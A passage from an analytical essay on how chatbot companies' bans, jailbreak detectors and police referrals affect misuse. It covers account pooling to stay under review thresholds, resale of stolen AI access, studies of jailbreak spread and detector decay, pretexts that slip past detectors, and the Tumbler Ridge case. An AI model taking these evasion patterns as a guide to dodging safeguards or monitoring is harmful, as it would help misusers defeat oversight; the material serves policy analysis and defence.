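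Pooling also weakens the detector. Suppose a service reviews any account that triggers five flags in a week. A group that triggers 40 flags from one account will be reviewed within a day or so, but if it spreads them evenly over 20 accounts, each triggers only two and none is reviewed. Human reviewers also see less of a user's earlier behaviour, because it is scattered over accounts that appear unrelated.

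Bans may not have created this trade, since people have other reasons to use it. Automated registration lets them use one free trial after another, and pooling lets them share the cost of a subscription. Others buy access because of where they live. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to leading American models in China. Even if AI companies stopped banning people for dangerous requests, much of the demand for disposable accounts would remain.

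Stolen access is another source of supply. Okta, which sells login security, found sellers offering AI access at discounts of 70 to 90 per cent, according to Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*. One service, which apparently ran on promotional cloud credits, had almost 900 active users. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if an AI company bans the first account, according to 龙's report on an interview with John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*.

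With that guarantee, a ban only briefly interrupts the buyer's access. The penalty S in the earlier model falls almost to zero for the person who misuses the chatbot, and the seller bears the loss. Sellers can pass that loss on in their prices, so bans may still make misuse more expensive. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports from Google's September edition that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, and links the rise to sharply higher demand. Bans could also have contributed by making accounts scarcer, but we can't separate the two effects from prices alone.

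When an account is stolen, enforcement can also punish its innocent owner. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a reseller that charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models while one victim company faced almost $1 million in costs. Cutting off the stolen access stops the charges, but if the AI company closes the whole account, the victim loses access too. But theft on this scale is hard to hide. In another case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which a spending cap would catch without anyone reading a prompt.

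Hackers who hide behind relays leave different traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that AI companies analyse network data for signs of relays, and says this data helps it disrupt them. This recommendation is close to the remedy Sanchirico preferred.

Speed is a harder problem for bans. Mitchell describes attackers who took less than six hours to plan, build and run a large-scale campaign to harvest login details, using an AI coding chatbot. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes hackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. A ban that follows a day of human review would come too late to stop a six-hour attack, although it could prevent the next one. Stopping fast attacks therefore depends more on refusals and automatic blocks, even though these are the responses users can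 most easily probe.

### Underground tools and open-weight models

A banned hacker can also leave the mainstream services. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the underground market for criminal AI tools matured in 2025, and that several products each helped with phishing, malware and finding vulnerabilities. Almost every notable tool advertised help with phishing.

Some of these products run on models from the companies their customers might want to avoid. A toolkit called Xanthorox was advertised as a private, custom-built AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found in its February 2026 investigation that it ran on commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled all the accounts and projects that it could connect to the toolkit. It concluded that hackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. Hackers who move to an underground tool like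 this one reach commercial models through a middleman, and one company's ban can then cut off many of them at once.

Others get little for their money. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one "unrestricted" AI service. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act like an AI without limits, and it mostly retold public articles about cybersecurity. It did not have the automatic scanning or the viruses that change their own code that it advertised.

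The Mistral model matters more than the fraud because developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and no company sees the prompts or has an account to close. In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using malware against Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. The malware reached the model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials, but the group could run a copy of the model elsewhere. Google did not report that any chatbot had refused or banned APT28 beforehand, so the case shows that an alternative exists but doesn't show that a sanction pushed anyone towards it.

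Hackers' behaviour suggests that open-weight models have not been good enough for all of them. In May 2026 Google still saw both state-backed and criminal groups using commercial models, and people would have little reason to pay for stolen access to Claude or Gemini if a free download worked equally well. Convenience may explain part of this, since running a large model requires expensive hardware. The gap may also be closing, as the Positive Technologies study, according to Kommersant, rates the results of open-weight models on cyber tasks as comparable to those of closed systems.

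A hacker banned by one AI company can also send the next request to another. The May report by Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked group whose software combined accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could make switching harder by sharing what they know about such groups, but that would not stop a group from using a model on its own computers.

A good alternative changes how a user responds to one company's sanctions. In the earlier worked example, a user who could conceal their intent gave up only when the penalty S reached 20. Suppose another model now offers the same user help worth 3, after allowing for lower quality and setup effort, with no risk of detection. The user asks candidly until S reaches about 3.3, conceals their intent until S reaches 5, and then switches to the other model.

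At a penalty of 6, the company would find no misuse by this user, open or hidden, and might conclude that its policy had deterred them. How much harm the policy prevented would depend on why the other model was worth only 3 to the hacker. If that model was weaker, the hacker now gets worse help. If it was just as capable but a nuisance to install, the help is as dangerous as before, and the company can no longer see it.

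## How detectors lose accuracy as jailbreaks change

The hackers in Google's reports made up their own cover stories, but many people who want to get past a chatbot's safeguards find it easier to copy a jailbreak posted online. The company then sees the same text repeatedly and can train a detector on it. Whether these users become harder to detect therefore depends on how quickly new jailbreaks replace old ones.

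### Who shares jailbreaks

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who openly published their attempts to make chatbots misbehave. Their paper, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), included senior research scientists, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most made these attempts in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public, and one wanted a job doing it. Social credit was also a motive. About 100,000 people saw one person's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

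The interviewees all said they didn't want to do harm. But Inie and colleagues chose people who shared their work openly, and acknowledged that nobody was likely to tell them about a crime.

Sexual fiction is another common motive. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about intimate role-play with chatbots, describes users who wanted explicit storylines. Some shared screenshots of conversations that a filter should presumably have stopped. A collection of prompts gathered for *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) from Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites gives a rough idea of the scale. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks in that collection and set aside 1,036 as role-play, often long stories designed to get explicit content out of a model.

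Some people offer a model packaged with a jailbreak as a service, and the underground sellers described earlier charge criminals for similar products. Most people who try to get round a refusal probably don't belong to any of these groups. In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, about a quarter of weekly chatbot users had tried it, and they were younger and more often male than the rest.

### How a prompt spreads and dies

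Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks posted by 803 accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the accounts (79 per cent) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most productive of these refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers.

The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording to trace how they spread. Most groups had fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt prompts that work, while ineffective ones soon disappear.

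Successful prompts can also stop working once the developer trains the model to refuse them. The best-known early family, DAN ("do anything now"), stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly for this reason. When Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 71 per cent of them worked less than one time in ten. But lightly rewording the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48 to 86 per cent, so OpenAI had blocked particular wordings more thoroughly than the ideas behind them.

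More recent prompts seem to work far less often. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models. Only about 1 to 3 per cent succeeded, depending on the platform they came from. In the 2023 study, prompts from the largest groups had succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the older GPT-3.5. The two studies chose and tested their prompts differently, so the gap doesn't measure progress precisely, but a beginner who copied a prompt from a forum in 2025 would usually have failed.

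### The end of Reddit's main forum

Reddit closed its largest jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that the forum had over 229,000 members, up from about 13,500 in the 2023 data, and that they had no warning. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* confirms the closure and attributes it to Reddit's rule against breaking the site. It also describes a harmful use of the forum, in which one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another user supplied the fake.

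PiunikaWeb reported that members moved to Discord servers and that some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures. Nobody seems to have counted how many gave up instead. Because so many people posted only once, a good number may not have followed.

The move matters because Discord is harder to monitor. In 2023 one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found that users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Closing a public forum encourages this kind of collective concealment. It also deprives model developers of publicly shared jailbreaks, which Inie and colleagues note they used as a resource. Developers lose less than outside researchers do, because they still see a secret prompt when somebody types it into the chatbot. Closing the forum also makes jailbreaks harder for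 casual users to find, which was presumably one reason for closing it.

### A detector that ages

Piet and colleagues measured how much worse a detector performs as jailbreaks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Using the first month's data, they trained a small language model to classify each prompt as a jailbreak or not, then tested it on the following months without retraining it.

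A detector that was not updated missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later, with the false positive rate at about 0.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 jailbreaks, it would miss 20 at first and 550 after nine months, though it would still catch more than nine in ten.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector each week on prompts labelled by people, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method in which the detector labelled each week's new prompts itself. They added these prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, retrained the detector, and used it on the next week's prompts. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, again at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Retraining on perfect human labels gave the same result.

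Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If this week's prompts resemble last week's, the detector still recognises them, and training on them prepares it for next week's slightly different ones. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month and retrained only every two months, retraining on its own labels did not improve the detector, while retraining on human labels still did.

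Retraining takes little computing power by the standards of an AI company, because the detector is tiny next to a leading chatbot. The researchers trained it on a single processor. However, when they retrained it on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it did slightly worse than with no retraining.

### How far to trust the numbers

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from a website where users voted on which prompts worked. The researchers did not know how often each prompt was used on a given day, so they simulated it. For each day they drew ten prompts at random, favouring either those with the most votes, as a novice might, or those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They attached a different harmful request to each. The 3,000 examples came from only 76 original prompts, each appearing about 40 times on average. Once a prompt has appeared in this data,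 it will probably appear again, which must help the detector's weekly retraining. In real traffic, people also make small changes of their own to the prompts.

Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't write their prompts to get past it. This is reasonable for someone who copies a prompt from a website. It is less reasonable when a company bans people based on what its detector flags, because a banned user learns that something gave them away.

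The data does not show that penalties caused jailbreaks to change, because it contains no warnings, suspensions or bans. Piet and colleagues think jailbreaks evolved because developers trained their models to refuse the old ones, so users needed new ones to get an answer. If that is right, refusals were enough to make people change their wording, and the detector lost accuracy as a side effect. Fashion may also have contributed, since people sometimes vote for a prompt because it is new or funny.

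### New wording that is no more complex

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They used 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. They reasoned that if users and developers were in an arms race, jailbreaks should be more complex than ordinary conversation and grow more complex over time.

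They compared about 104,000 of the conversations on 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how far a computer could compress the text. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, 33 showed a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length, but a randomly chosen successful jailbreak was longer than a normal message only about 60 per cent of the time. Users' messages did not become noticeably more complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic, meaning less abusive, obscene or threatening.

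The evidence for a trend over time is weaker than the 2.2 million figure suggests, because only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period. Replies also improved in a single step, in June 2023, which doesn't show that chatbots keep getting safer. Creo and colleagues attribute that improvement to updates to the models behind the site.

A more serious problem is that the researchers identified jailbreaks by automated toxicity scores, most of them from a program that rates how offensive a text is. They labeled a conversation an attempted jailbreak if the user's messages scored above a threshold, a successful one if the replies did too, and normal otherwise. This method could flag someone who swears at a chatbot about a spreadsheet, and it would miss a polite request for a phishing email for a made-up security course.

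The study could therefore easily miss a shift from crude requests to polite ones. The toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same, which is slight evidence against a very large shift, since toxicity should have fallen if many people had cleaned up their language. But a few hundred careful users among hundreds of thousands of conversations would not noticeably change the average.

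Shen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. The jailbreaks they collected grew longer from month to month in 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. Enthusiasts had polished these prompts for publication, whereas the other study measured whatever visitors typed, and most of those visitors had probably never seen a jailbreak forum. In June 2023, replies in that study became less toxic and published jailbreaks reached one of their peaks in length. Enthusiasts may have responded to a stricter model by writing longer prompts, but a match in one month between two studies can't establish that.

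The findings of Creo and colleagues are also compatible with the detector losing accuracy over time. A detector fails on wording that differs from its training data, even if the new wording is no more complicated. Effective lies are often short. For example, "This is for a competition" worked on Gemini, and it is simpler than most of the jailbreaks on Reddit.

### What retraining cannot reach

The fourth link is weak for copied jailbreaks. If a company's detector performs anywhere near as well as the retrained one did, pasting in a well-known jailbreak makes a user much easier to spot than asking plainly would, whereas the disguise in the worked example near the start lowered the chance of detection. Few people with an innocent question paste in several hundred words telling a chatbot to ignore its rules. A separate detector can still recognise the prompt even if it works on the chatbot.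 This helps a company that relies on strict enforcement, but a flag shows only that somebody used a jailbreak. Most of the people in the British survey who tried to get round a refusal were exploring or having fun, so a company that bans everyone it flags will mostly ban people like these.

Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were not in its training data. It caught only 10 and 14 per cent of those that produced a harmful reply. A second system caught 51 and 79 per cent of the new attacks. When a chatbot gave a harmful reply, this system separated the suspected jailbreak from the request, attached it to ten other forbidden requests and checked whether a model answered those as well. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to new methods, which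 they can then add to the training data.

But this second system only recognises jailbreaks that work for many different requests. A story written for one purpose, such as a nurse asking about fatal drug combinations, makes no sense when attached to a request for malware, so the test would miss it. Piet and colleagues deliberately left such single-purpose prompts out of their data because people can't reuse or share them. That limit was sensible for their study, but it excludes pretexts, the form of concealment that users learn most directly from a refusal.

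Weekly retraining could make this blind spot worse. If the detector classifies a false story as harmless, the story goes into the training data as an example of harmless use, which makes next week's detector more likely to let similar stories through. Human labellers could make the same mistake because they would see only the same text.

Pretexts are also common among people who are trying hard. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming challenge with nine tasks. When participants used a single approach, they most often placed the request in an innocent-looking context. This was also the only approach that was part of at least one successful attempt on every task. Participants in a challenge don't have to fear a ban, so the result shows that people use pretexts to get an answer even when no one will punish them.

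Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts at misuse, 900 use copied jailbreaks and 100 use pretexts, and that the detector misses 80 per cent of the pretexts. An old detector that misses 5.5 per cent of the jailbreaks would miss about 130 attempts in total. Weekly retraining reduces that to about 83. If the company then bans everyone it catches, and 60 of the 900 switch to pretexts of their own, the total rises back to about 130. The company would still see an excellent detection rate for jailbreaks throughout. Retraining would still reduce the total if most of those 60 gave up instead, or if people used to copying jailbreaks found it too hard to invent a convincing story.

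## The Tumbler Ridge ban, the second account and reports to police

After a detector flags an account, a person has to decide what to do about it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself.

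### From the flag to the second account

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referring the account to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had discussed gun violence in the conversations, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

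About eight months later, the shooter killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with them. The company had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the system had missed her.

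OpenAI had previously learned about an attacker from a police announcement. On 1 January 2025, a soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. After police identified him, an OpenAI investigator looked for his account and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the explosion. He had also openly asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information, apparently because he wanted to hide his identity from a phone company.

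OpenAI then set up an internal channel, AutoInvestigator, to alert staff to worrying activity. According to The Star, this monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. So between the two cases, OpenAI had become better at noticing dangerous conversations. In the second case, the account was flagged, but the police did not get the information because OpenAI decided not to pass it on.

### What the second account could mean

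The public evidence doesn't establish that the ban drove a dangerous user into hiding. O'Leary did not say when the shooter opened the second account, and if it was older than the ban, the ban cannot have prompted it. Still, paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) and Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) both describe the account as a way round the ban. That is also the natural reading of the letter, where the account appears under a promise to get better at catching banned users who return.

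What the shooter typed on the second account is also unknown. She may have discussed violence as openly as before, in which case the detector missed it and the ban had not taught her to disguise her intent. She may have used pretexts or vaguer wording, which would fit the claim that punishment teaches concealment. Or she may have used the account for something harmless, because she no longer wanted to discuss violence with a chatbot or had moved those conversations to another service.

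If the shooter opened the second account after the ban, she concealed at least her identity. As with the hackers' pooled accounts, a new account with no known link to the old one would have hidden her earlier behaviour from OpenAI's reviewers. A reviewer who didn't know what had happened in June might have thought a remark minor when it would otherwise have been alarming.

Only the user learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her. A referral would have given police about eight months to act, although nobody can say whether they would have found grounds to intervene. OpenAI might have learned more by leaving the account open and monitoring it, but it would have kept serving someone whose conversations already worried its staff.

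### Looser rules and more referrals

Under OpenAI's rule in 2025, as Gizmodo described it, a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary's letter says the company had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the relaxed criteria.

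That changes what "imminent" means in practice. Nobody has suggested that the shooter was about to attack in June, yet the account would now qualify for a report to police. The letter also doesn't say whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had banned while the stricter rule applied. If it relaxed the criteria before the attack, as the dates suggest, a recheck might have found this one.

In April 2026 OpenAI described an extra stage between review and referral to police. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, still involves only the company and the user. OpenAI therefore usually responds to a violent user as it did in June 2025, with a ban but no referral.

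On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not publish the number of conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved or how many cases led to arrests. The Star reported 800 million weekly users early in the year, so 200 referrals would be one for every four million users. The referrals could reflect a rise in dangerous conversations, better detection or just the looser criteria.

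OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company announced the reports alongside other changes, such as letting ChatGPT end conversations when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing bans or police referrals by country. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a fall in referrals could mean that fewer people were planning violence or that more were keeping quiet about it.

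As evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to the second story, which Rijo takes from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, the farmer was accused of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

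The dates suggest the man was arrested around 20 June, so this referral probably wasn't one of the 200. If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child, and it was possible only because he wrote openly for two months. But his lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A violent message can look quite different if the chatbot suggested the idea or was helping to write a story.

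### The argument for telling the police

A chatbot company may be the only party that knows what a user is considering. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that a threat is in some ways easier to judge in a chatbot conversation than in a search for "how to bomb", because the conversation contains much more information. Marple thinks police should decide which threats are credible. He wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime.

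In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) draws on a similar duty in the law on therapists. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* concerned a patient who told clinicians that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or ought to recognise, that a patient is seriously likely to attack an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 US states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it and four do neither. Researchers have since tried to measure how such laws affect candour in therapy and violence.

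The duty depends on special knowledge of a danger and a particular relationship with the person who poses it. AI companies can have that knowledge, especially when a classifier has flagged a conversation and a person has read it, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge account. Lior argues that the duty might fit AI companies more easily than therapists, because therapists must break a professional promise of confidentiality to fulfill it, while companies that run general-purpose chatbots have made a much weaker promise.

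Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father is suing over the death of his son, a Gemini user. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that Google never restricted it. If so, Google had repeated warnings of a danger to the user, and perhaps to others.

A looser threshold for reporting users to the police could identify more attackers even if it led many of them to hide their plans. Suppose that reviewers see 2,000 worrying accounts in a quarter, and ten of the owners will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 50 accounts, including those of two attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 500, including those of six attackers. If some attackers hear about the looser rule and keep their plans out of the chat, reviewers will still refer more attackers than under the strict rule,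 as long as fewer than two-thirds do so.

That argument assumes the police can do something useful with a referral. In the Tarasoff case, the clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned the patient, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff.

### False alarms and people who stop talking

Under the looser rule in the example, police also receive the names of 446 more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI gave this kind of error as its reason for restraint, telling the New York Times that it was concerned about reporting incidents that might turn out to be nothing, given how distressing an interrogation can be. If a teenager had been writing a horror story, a report could bring police officers to the door, and the parents could learn of it at the same moment.

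Marple suspected that OpenAI also worried a report to the police might reveal that ChatGPT had made a threat worse, for instance by supplying useful scenarios in a discussion of a mass shooting. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI's later change of policy doesn't show which mattered more.

Marple accepted that there would be false positives, including people writing fiction, people engaging in fantasy and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds. A good test is meant to look real, so a reviewer can't always tell it from a plan. A red-teamer, who already risks a ban for unsolicited testing, could therefore also face a police inquiry.

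Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, believes companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats but opposes a legal one. His staff research where a user lives, what the user has posted elsewhere and whether the user has the means to carry out a threat. Zadig argued that if the law forced companies to do this for the police, the companies might become government agents, and their investigations could count as unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police.

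US law sets a stricter duty for apparent child sexual abuse material, which companies must report once they know about it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Abusive images are usually easier to identify than a plan for violence, yet a study of that reporting system still found problems with the quality of reports and with overloaded police. A duty to report every violent remark could produce a similar volume of much vaguer reports.

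Lior raises further problems with applying the therapists' rule to AI companies. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. The patient in the Tarasoff case had also made clear whom he meant to kill, but many violent chats have no identifiable target, and nobody has said publicly that the Tumbler Ridge account named one. A very broad duty might also encourage companies to stop monitoring chats so that they can say they didn't know about a threat. Lior expects courts to reject that excuse when a company has deliberately avoided finding out.

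Reporting users to the police can also harm people who need help and have no plan to hurt anyone. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in 1,000 of them stopped confiding for fear of the police, that would be roughly 1,000 people a week. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, but a frightened person may not know or believe this. Some would move to another service, as one user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed did after only a refusal.

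### What companies tell users about referral

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined what users could learn about referral from 27 public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three evaluators compared each company's documents with conditions such as serious harm, an imminent danger and an identifiable target, which the researchers had drawn partly from the rules on confidential counselling and private messages. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 points they judged.

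Of the six companies, only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer. The limit appears in OpenAI's safety notice, but its privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes, so the finding depends on which document takes priority. Anthropic's documents allow it to make referrals over serious harm to people or property at its sole discretion. None of the six companies disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral or stated that it tells the user afterwards.

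The silence after a referral affects how it could teach people to hide their intent. A banned user finds out at the next login, but a user whom a company reports may learn of it only when police arrive, or never. Everyone else learns from the news. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. She said that she used Claude as a diary, according to a headline that Cheon and colleagues cite. Whether or not she was dangerous, other people who use a chatbot as a diary could easily learn from that story to hide their thoughts from it.

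Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish which facts count towards a referral, such as a target, a means, a time or signs of preparation, but not how their detectors work. People who were merely venting would then know whether they risked a referral, and might speak more freely. A careful attacker would also learn from the list what to leave out. This is a serious objection, but many people who write about violence to a chatbot are probably not so careful. The Las Vegas attacker, for example, asked one where to buy explosives on his route.

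Their own threshold falls between OpenAI's old rule and a duty to report everything. They would usually reserve referrals for imminent danger to an identifiable target, and answer lesser concerns with warnings, account restrictions and advice about counselling. They would make an exception when a conversation shows concrete preparation, such as getting a weapon or scouting a place, and a human reviewer has confirmed both the intent and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Nobody can tell whether this exception would have covered Tumbler Ridge without seeing the June 2025 conversations.

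They would also have companies send police only the information needed to prevent the danger. That protects the rest of a user's private conversations, but the Brazilian lawyer's complaint shows the risk that an excerpt can leave out context that would clear someone. One solution would be for companies to include the chatbot's side of every exchange they refer.

### How much people confide when others may read it

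Much of the evidence that oversight makes people less open comes from government surveillance. Cheon and colleagues cite studies of what happened after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and people searched less often for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. These people apparently avoided lawful subjects rather than disguising forbidden ones. Reading an encyclopedia is also quite different from telling a chatbot about a wish to hurt someone.

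Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, depression or relationship trouble. The researchers then described four privacy controls, one at a time, and asked how each would change the participant's willingness to use the chatbot, compared with not having that control.

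The option to delete conversations or accounts raised participants' willingness to use the chatbot the most, ahead of more technical protections such as processing messages only on the user's device. Participants often doubted that deletion would remove everything. They saw a second form of identification at login as protective, but requiring it made them less willing to use the chatbot because it got in the way at a vulnerable moment.

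These answers suggest that people care whether a record of their distress is kept. But Kwesi and colleagues did not ask about human reviewers or the police, and they measured only what people said they would do. Their sample was also limited to people who already confided in chatbots, so it left out anyone who was too afraid to do so at all.

Many users may be open with chatbots because they misunderstand their legal protections. Interviews from 2025 on mental-health use, which Kwesi and colleagues build on, indicate that users often believe medical privacy law protects these conversations, although most chatbots fall outside it. Users also tended to see less risk in revealing their emotions than their financial details. People who believe a chat is confidential have no reason to hide anything in it from the police, but the first widely reported arrest could quickly change that belief.

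No published study seems to have measured what users told chatbots before and after referral became widely known. Cheon and colleagues leave to future research whether knowing about referral makes people less likely to seek help. An AI company could use its own logs to compare how often users confided violent or suicidal thoughts before and after the news about Tumbler Ridge, with conversations about work or cooking as a control. It would have to exclude the many people who only asked about the shooting. If users confided such thoughts less often, the company would still struggle to tell whether they were hiding them or no longer had them.

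### Lawsuits and new laws

The courts may decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report before researchers know how reporting affects users' candour. Families of victims filed the first seven lawsuits, and school staff and people who were students at the time filed 30 more in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

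The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter's conversations. In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. That argument does not address whether the company had a duty. On 21 September the province announced its own case in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). If such suits succeed, companies will have a strong reason to refer doubtful cases to police, because a family can sue over a missed threat, while a false alarm mostly harms the user.

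US law permits companies to disclose conversations in an emergency but does not require it, according to Cheon and colleagues' October 2026 analysis. The permission comes from the Stored Communications Act, a law about services such as email, and the researchers leave open whether it directly covers chatbots. States have begun to regulate chatbots in other ways. California, for example, requires suicide-prevention protocols.

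Canada's government has introduced a bill, the Safe Social Media Act or Bill C-34, that covers major chatbots. Under the chatbot provisions in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a company would have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies it told. The provisions would not require it to report threats to the police. The company would normally have to publish the plan containing this information, but not the circumstances of individual cases. These disclosures would provide some of the baseline that OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals lacks.

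The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general regretted that the bill did not require AI companies to report violent content. Sharma said the federal minister responsible, Marc Miller, preferred guidelines. A later statement on BC Gov News asks for a national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence or self-harm to police. This would extend police reporting to self-harm cases, which OpenAI said in 2025 it was not referring to police.

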